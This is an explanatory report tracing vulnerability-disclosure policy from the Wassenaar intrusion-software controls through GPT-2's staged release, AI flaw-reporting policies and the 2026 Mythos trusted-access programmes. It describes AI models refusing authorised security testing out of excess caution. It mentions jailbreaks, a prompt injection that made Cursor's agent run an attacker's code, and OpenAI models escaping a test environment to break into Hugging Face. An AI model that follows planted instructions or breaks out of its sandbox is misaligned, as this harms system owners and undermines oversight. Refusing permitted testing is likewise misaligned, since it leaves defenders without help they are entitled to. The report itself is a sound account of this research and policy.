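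Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before designers finished SSL's third version. That seems right, but companies also left the weak options in place for 15 years after the rules changed. These studies measured how many servers were exposed, not how many attackers took advantage. Katie Moussouris cited the 1990s controls as an argument against the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that the earlier controls had "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation", but the public evidence does not show exploitation on that scale.

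### The Wassenaar Arrangement and spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and agree to control their export. It has no treaty powers. Members decide on changes by consensus each December, and each country then writes its own rules.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added controls on intrusion software, which Britain had proposed, and on systems that monitor whole networks, which France had proposed. In 2011 Egyptian protesters who broke into a state security office had found an offer to supply FinFisher, spyware sold by the British-German company Gamma. In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked FinFisher to attacks on Bahraini activists. It also found spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team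 on the computer of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and others campaigned for export controls because the companies were selling to governments that jailed and tortured dissidents.

Wassenaar defined intrusion software as software designed or modified "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'". The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program so that it ran instructions from outside. This definition fits spyware, but it also fits almost any serious exploit. Modern operating systems have built-in defences, such as moving programs around in memory so that attackers cannot find them, and an exploit has to get past these before it can run its own code.

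The drafters tried to allow for this by restricting only the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" needed to develop it, rather than the software itself. They seem to have had in mind the control panel that a company sells to the secret police. But the know-how for developing an exploit also counts as "technology", and researchers often have to explain it when they report a flaw.

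### The US proposal of May 2015

European Union countries began applying the new controls at the end of 2014. On 20 May 2015, the United States published its own proposal, which was stricter than many researchers had expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, confirmed that the controls covered some products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its network. They also covered unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that included or supported zero-day exploits, and it could ask applicants for their source code.

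Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea and writes to the manufacturer. Merely describing the flaw would probably not need a licence, but explaining how to turn it into a working exploit might. The bureau promised to look favourably on exports to a "foreign commercial partner", but this meant a company with a contract, and a researcher who reports a flaw unprompted has no contract with the manufacturer. Explaining the exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office could also count as an export.

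American export rules did not generally cover published information, so a researcher could post full details of a vulnerability on a public mailing list without a licence. The proposal would therefore have made full disclosure legally simpler than telling the vendor first, which the government did not want.

The bureau admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses. Rules on military and foreign affairs are legally exempt from the requirement to seek public comment, but the bureau gave the public 60 days to respond. Among other things, it asked whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research, audits, testing or screening".

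The bureau later counted almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Its lawyer Neil Martin and Tim Willis, who later announced Project Zero's disclosure rules, argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug and get it fixed, and that a company's staff should be able to discuss flaws with each other wherever they worked. Other security companies wrote that attacks cross borders within minutes, while a licence could take weeks, and that criminals would not apply for one.

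Collin Anderson, a researcher who had studied surveillance of Iranian internet users, argued in a report for the digital rights group Access that March that the Wassenaar text was narrower than many critics believed. It did not control exploits themselves, and it exempted information in the public domain. His reading of the 2013 text was reasonable, but the US proposal had fewer exceptions. After the proposal came out, he joined Access, the EFF, Human Rights Watch and others in asking the bureau to narrow it, though they still wanted to control spyware.

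The case for the rule became stronger two weeks before the comments closed. On 5 July 2015, someone published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files. The company had denied doing business with Sudan, but the files included an invoice to Sudan's intelligence service. Most critics of the rule did not deny that the spyware trade existed, which would have been hard to do after the leak.

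### Researchers on the delegation

By the end of July, the bureau had said it would rewrite the proposal. In December, 125 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to reconsider the controls, and in January 2016 two House committees questioned officials about them. In March, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would try to remove the technology control from the Wassenaar list. Changing only the American rule would not have been enough, because researchers in the United States also need information from colleagues in countries such as Britain and Japan, which follow the same list.

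The government then put security specialists, including Moussouris, on its delegation. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the 2013 wording had "inadvertently" brought disclosure and incident response under export controls, and that the group spent years renegotiating it. She is describing her own work, but the revised list contains the exemptions she mentions.

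The other members did not agree to the main changes in 2016, but in December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it and analysing it with those responsible for fixing it. Incident response covers sharing information with those who have to deal with an attack. Members also narrowed the software control to programs that command and control intrusion software, and excluded ordinary tools for updating software.

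Under the exemptions, the researcher in Chicago could now send the Korean company a full explanation. But two researchers in different countries may still be sharing controlled technology if they privately develop an exploit together without involving anyone who could fix the flaw. Selling an exploit to a broker does not count as disclosure.

The United States did not put the controls into effect until March 2022. Its final rule lets people export controlled security tools to most countries without a licence, but they need one for many government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and for any customer they have reason to believe will break into systems without the owner's permission. Microsoft complained that it could be hard to tell whether a foreign researcher was working for a government, but the bureau kept the restriction.

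Researchers did better here than in most of their disputes with governments, partly because they could point to an everyday email that would need a licence. Officials had not intended that and could fix it without abandoning spyware controls. The researchers also had a formal way to object, and large companies and members of Congress supported them. The seats on the delegation mattered because Wassenaar works by consensus, so a single country could have blocked the changes, and someone had to explain to foreign officials how people actually report flaws. In the 1990s, by contrast, Bernstein spent eight years in court without getting a final ruling on whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

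### Effects on research and spyware sales

Limited evidence suggests that the 2013 controls hindered research. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent more than $1 million on lawyers and decided that the rules in Japan were too uncertain. In Britain, a student, Grant Willcox, left exploits out of his published dissertation, citing the Wassenaar controls and his university's ethics rules.

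Such cases were embarrassing, but the Zero Day Initiative returned to Tokyo in 2016, under a new owner and before Wassenaar had agreed to the exemptions. The problem therefore seems to have been legal uncertainty more than a ban. Large companies could pay lawyers to resolve it, but people working alone could not, and some may have dropped projects without anyone hearing about it. European researchers went on reporting flaws under the original wording for three years. The 2015 proposal in the United States never took effect, so its critics' prediction of disaster was never tested.

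The controls' effect on spyware depended largely on which government issued the licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries in 2015 and withdrew it the next year, after the leak. In 2017 journalists at the Dutch site De Correspondent asked European governments for their records on surveillance technology exports. The governments that answered had approved 317 exports and refused 14. These figures suggest that licensing was not strict, although companies may not have applied for licences for the worst sales.

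Germany was tougher. It has required a licence for sales of such spyware outside the EU since 2015. Prosecutors investigated FinFisher's German company for supplying Turkey without a licence. The company shut down in 2022 after prosecutors seized its accounts, and in 2023 they charged four former managers. This is probably the best example of the controls working as the human rights groups had hoped, and it took about eight years.

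Pegasus, the most notorious spyware of the period, came from NSO Group in Israel. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, though it follows its export control lists, and the Israeli defence ministry approved NSO's sales to governments that used Pegasus against journalists and activists. Licensing could not stop these exports because the government issuing the licences wanted them to go ahead. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricted American companies from supplying it with technology.

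## AI developers adopt disclosure rules, from GPT-2 to flaw reporting

On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a phrase from earlier debates over software flaws. AI researchers usually published their models for anyone to download, and many thought the comparison was wrong. A vendor can fix a software flaw with a patch, but there is no equivalent fix for the public's willingness to believe fake news stories. People who later wrote rules for reporting flaws in AI models faced a similar problem.

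### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and could turn a sentence or two into a page of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news and phishing emails. It published a small version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full version with 1.5 billion, the training code and the training data.

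OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same model. It hoped the delay would limit who did so first and give people time to discuss the risks, but said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected outsiders studied the ones it still withheld. It released the full model on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The scores in the table come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found each version's text.

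| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Readers found text from the largest version of GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the version before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their own ideology.

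OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If the program also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in every hundred was machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

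By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version before OpenAI released the full one, to show that withholding it was futile. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was more likely not very dangerous than kept safe by the delay, since anyone could download the August version, which was almost as convincing as the full one. But some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and spammers have no reason to disclose which program they use.

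### What the critics said

The EFF told OpenAI to stop using the phrase "responsible disclosure". Researchers who withhold details of a software flaw are giving the vendor time to fix it, and they intend to publish later. OpenAI had no vendor to notify and, in February, no date for releasing the full GPT-2 model. The EFF argued that withholding the model would not reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public learned little about them. It also criticized OpenAI for letting some journalists try the full model but not academics, who could have checked its claims.

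In *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Photo editing had also frightened people, he wrote, but they had learned to distrust photographs. If OpenAI still wanted a delay, he thought it should commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

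Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that copying the model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. Withholding it would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, much as a software vendor gets time before a flaw is published. But a government running a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, more than many people who wanted to study or resist such campaigns could afford. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

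His estimate explains why the delay was a weak defence against the attackers he feared most, though it could still slow down spammers and pranksters. OpenAI's decision to set no release date at first is harder to justify, because people waiting for withheld information about software at least know roughly when they will get it.

### From downloads to accounts

Release practice has changed so much that GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. According to Tech Policy Press, only Microsoft got the model itself, while customers paid to send it text and receive a reply. Companies now commonly offer their most capable models this way. They can watch for abuse, close accounts and improve safeguards later, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model.

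They can also lose that control. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Companies still stage some releases, but they now do it by choosing who gets access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral board. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing early access over an unflattering report.

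OpenAI had also recommended in 2019 that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement, still supported this five years later. But according to Willison (2024), he had become very cautious about giving governments new powers because he doubted that anyone could take them back.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, thought both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed too much from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they asked whether publishing a piece of research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, so they did not intend their answer to settle whether to publish.

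Shevlane and Dafoe first considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publication does little extra harm. But they refused to count the chance that another research group would publish the same thing. If every group used that excuse, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Under that test, the Brown students could not excuse their release by saying someone else would have done the same.

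The next factor was who could use the published material. Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe placed in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in this group depends on what researchers publish. A paper helps experts, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford the training. Security researchers had made the same distinction between describing a flaw and releasing a working exploit.

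Defenders gain from publication only if it tells them something new and they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked how many extra people would work on a defence and whether an effective defence was possible. Detailed instructions for making a new virus are of little use to doctors if nobody can develop a vaccine. In the 1960s, a design for enriching uranium would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped it build better bunkers.

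Even a good fix may spread slowly. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. He said the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every affected building by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, the same complaint their predecessors had made about Alfred Hobbs in the 1850s.

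By these tests, software flaws are unusually good candidates for disclosure. Other people can often find them, a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, and computers can install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to stop because it often exploits ordinary social habits. They also thought that most potential attackers lacked AI researchers' expertise, while defenders such as Facebook employed experts who might make the same discoveries on their own. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

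One of their own examples is a good test of this view. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Criminals can also train their systems to evade it.

But Shevlane and Dafoe seem too pessimistic about companies, which can protect themselves fairly easily by calling the executive back on a known number before sending any money. To do that, a company only needs to know that voice cloning works. Publishing a warning and withholding the code would give companies much of the benefit with less of the risk, which is close to what Scott Culp of Microsoft wanted for software flaws in 2001. Shevlane and Dafoe seem right about families, because a warning would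 do less for an elderly person who gets a call from a grandchild's cloned voice.

They also overestimated how reliably software flaws get fixed. Many users ignored the patch for Code Red, and many open-source flaws still have no patch. Their argument depends on what an AI model does. If a model finds flaws in software, the defence is an ordinary patch, with the usual delays.

### Safe harbours for people who test AI

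When companies began keeping their models on their own servers, outsiders looking for flaws came to depend on those companies for access. A researcher can test a copy of Windows at home, but testing a hosted model requires an account, which the company can close. The company's terms usually forbid the requests a tester has to make, such as asking for dangerous instructions to see whether the model refuses.

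In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They asked each AI company to promise that, if people tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy, it would not sue them (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) for doing so.

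The second promise is harder to keep. A company can take months to decide whether to sue, but its filters have to react while the person is typing, when a researcher and a criminal may look identical. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profit groups vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Appeals help people without connections, but a slow appeal could still ruin a project.

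The group also reported that researchers chose safer topics to avoid trouble and shared sensitive findings only with friends. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, so nobody knows how common these practices were. Companies offered researchers access programmes, but outsiders had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for help, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's exemption for security research did not clearly cover tests for bias or other harmful behaviour in AI. In August 2024 the industry group Hacking Policy Council (2024) and several academics told the office that many people had signed a letter supporting protection for such work. They took the signatures as a sign that legal uncertainty was discouraging research.

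That October the Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research. It called the relevant part of the Act "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", according to Ritti's *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (2024). The Librarian of Congress adopted all of the office's recommendations. These included renewing every existing exemption for which someone had requested renewal, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

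The refusal left AI testers with less legal certainty than people who test cars or voting machines. An exemption would have protected them from one kind of copyright claim, but it would not have solved their main practical problem, which was that a company could close their accounts for breaking its terms. It also would not have changed anti-hacking law.

### Flaws that vendors cannot patch

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The first mention they found was from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor told researchers that it would not accept reports about its AI.

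Companies whose disclosure policies cover AI mostly accept reports of conventional security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, three accepted reports of them. Only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, accepted reports of those.

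A disclosure policy that does not mention AI may still work in practice. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had such a policy and fixed a flaw that let hidden instructions in a text make its AI agent run an attacker's code. Although the cause was new, running an attacker's code is a familiar kind of damage, and the company could stop it.

Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is weak if the user wants help with a crime, because the victim is someone else. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour were not separate flaws that it could fix directly. These positions let the companies avoid paying for reports, but OpenAI's point is largely true.

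A 90-day disclosure deadline is hard to apply to a flaw in an AI model when nobody can say on which day the developer fixed it. A programmer can fix a file server that doesn't require a password by adding the missing check, but no single line of code makes a model flatter its users. Retraining the model or filtering its answers may make the flattery rarer, but a differently worded question may bring it back, and the retraining may make other answers worse.

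People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A reply that one user finds kind may strike another as flattery. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop working when a letter is abusive. Yet discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, while about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% may be too high because press coverage shapes the incident database. Still, Piao and colleagues reasonably want companies to track these problems, even if they do not pay for reports.

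The non-profit evaluator Transluce has two sets of disclosure rules, one of which covers security vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, 27 August 2026) counts a problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is bad, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, but it may wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort and both agree.

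Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. These flaws include deception, flattery and harmful answers about mental health. Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, for instance, publishing the finding could help people choose a safer one and would be little use to criminals.

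This division is sensible, but some problems do not fit it. Transluce generally counts universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, as security vulnerabilities. Its definition of a vulnerability requires a feasible fix, but Google says a complete fix may not exist. A filter that blocks the reported prompt might satisfy Transluce, even if a slightly reworded version gets past it. Software vendors had made similarly narrow fixes when they patched only the exact case in Project Zero's report.

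Transluce may withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can update all the copies. It may also give no advance warning to developers who offer researchers no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to make the promises Longpre and colleagues asked for.

### One flaw, many developers

A trick that works on one model often works on others, even those made by different companies. If a researcher tells only one developer, the others' users remain exposed, but telling all of them means that more people know about the trick and that the first company to publish reveals it before the rest are ready. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper whose 34 authors wanted a better way to handle this problem.

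Software products can share flaws too, but the maintainers of Log4j, for instance, could write one patch for everyone to use. Each AI developer has to retrain or filter its own models, and companies that build products on those models may not be able to change the models.

The paper proposed a standard report form that would record which system the researcher tested and when, how to reproduce the problem, and which of the developer's rules the answer broke. For bad answers, the form would also record how often they appeared. A model can give a different reply to the same prompt each time, so a single screenshot proves very little. A report that the prompt produced a harmful answer in 40 of 200 attempts, for example, is more useful to a developer.

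The paper's other main proposal was a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, somewhat as CERT/CC does for software. The centre would have to work out which products contained which models, and companies do not always disclose this information.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for reporting AI flaws. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people stay anonymous. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The group found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same flaw.

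FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual images of children. In the last case, it directs people to the proper authorities, because keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it asks for as few as six pieces of information, suggests who should receive the report, and can send it to several developers and coordinators at once. It stores nothing by default, and the researcher chooses the recipients.

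This design avoids the central store of unpatched flaws that critics feared in Europe's reporting rules and in Gold Eagle, but any recipient could still leak a report. It also makes flaws easier to report but not easier to fix. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with flaws they had found, and their complaints led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether people report more flaws with it or whether developers fix them faster.

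### State AI bills

Security researchers also use AI models to find flaws in other people's software, and new laws may affect that use indirectly. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten AI bills from seven American states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills place duties on large AI developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

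Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Michigan's bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", a term for large general-purpose models, and does not mention permission from the computer's owner. Disclose.io worries that a developer with this duty will refuse requests it has doubts about, even from someone a company has hired to test its network.

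Disclose.io says that this is an inference. Developers refused many hacking requests before anyone drafted these bills, and the bills' thresholds are very high. Michigan's applies to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test would cause. But a developer must respond to a request before knowing how much damage it will lead to, so it may restrict the skills that could lead to a disaster. The bills probably make refusals a little more likely, but it would be hard to separate their effect from the companies' own caution.

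Disclose.io considers Connecticut's wording the best. It defines a cyberattack as access without permission, or beyond the permission given, so an authorised test does not count as one. This keeps such tests out of the risks that developers must plan for, but does not forbid developers to block them. A rule that forbade blocking authorised tests would need some way to check permission, because an attacker could falsely claim to have it.

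## Claude Mythos and access for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before criminals or hostile states had anything similar. Choosing the users in advance meant that Anthropic did not have to judge most hacking requests. Independent researchers had to wait until October to apply for limited access.

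### Project Glasswing

According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work alone. Anthropic did not train it to hack. Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Now a user gives the model a program and a short instruction, and it reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

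On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

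Maintainers had already patched these examples. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once a patch is out, Anthropic can use the hash to prove that it knew the details in April.

The outside launch partners were Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model, but Anthropic did not name them. All the partners and other organisations could use it for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within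 90 days on what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

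Anthropic wrote that day that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the model, which blocked hacking requests that had both good and bad uses. The US government soon forced Anthropic to withdraw it for a few weeks.

In August Anthropic let business customers have Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code and suggest patches, but they could not give the model instructions. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model directly. This is probably right, although a skilled attacker who obtained a suggested patch for someone else's program could use it to work out the flaw.

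### How much better Mythos was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. Mosk reports that it solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack with 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the model might do worse against a company that noticed the attack.

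The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to develop working exploits for flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. In an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

These results are better evidence of Mythos' ability to exploit flaws than of its ability to find them. In its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found a clear jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. The thousands of flaws Anthropic reported do not resolve this uncertainty, because an older model might have found many of them with the same time and money.

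Chris Meserole, who heads an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told a House subcommittee in June that there had been no sudden jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) noted that forecasters had expected the best models to score 87% on a programming test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%, but that test does not measure hacking. He also cited a team that found 15 zero-days with AI in the spring of 2025 and Google's AI system, which found about 20 that summer. Going from about 20 to thousands in less than a year looks like a jump, unless Anthropic searched far more code.

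### Who qualifies for trusted access

OpenAI gave more people access than Anthropic did from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added higher tiers, the top one giving access to a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrow release. OpenAI could offer wider access with less risk because even its next model, GPT-5.5, scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

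In August OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic had a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for its weaker models. On 6 October it extended the program to Mythos and divided it into three tiers. The Glasswing partners moved into the top tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigate attacks, analyse malicious software, confirm reported flaws |
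| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Run authorised break-in tests, write exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test critical systems such as power grids, study the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Find flaws, review code, check patches, investigate attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced vulnerability research, write exploits, run authorised break-in tests |

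People who work alone can apply for either of OpenAI's tiers, but only for the lowest of Anthropic's. Defense Access covers bug bounty research and confirming that a flaw is real, while exploit development falls under Red Team Access. Researchers often have to write an exploit to convince a vendor, so it may be unclear which tier covers a request until the model refuses it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires individual applicants to prove their identity with a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. The L0pht hackers, who testified to the Senate under their handles, would have had to give their real names. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks and tightly controlled computers. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE. Otherwise, it needs at least two certified testers, a year-old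 business registration and evidence of recent work.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed the latter. It and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

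In an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* rules, Anthropic said it might turn an organisation down if a government could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. According to press reports, the NSA nevertheless got access to Mythos.

OpenAI's criteria are looser and harder to predict. Before the August changes, OpenAI said it considered an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours people with a reputation. Buying other OpenAI products did not guarantee access to the specialised model, and users could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

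Vetting the user does not guarantee that the model will stay within those limits. During internal tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online library of AI code. OpenAI then trained its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on a simulation of the incident to teach it which systems to leave alone, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

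Shao (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, that Google also has a program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most capable models, without the usual restrictions on hacking.

### Mosk's study of the first six months

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used the Glasswing launch to measure how access to Mythos affected the firms that had it. The 13 firms he studied were the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms over the period from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not get Mythos because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

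Mosk counted the flaws published each month in each firm's products and compared how fast the totals grew for the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms. He used logarithms because the Glasswing firms were much larger. He estimated a difference of 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784) relative to the Chinese firms'. For a firm that used to publish 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more each month.

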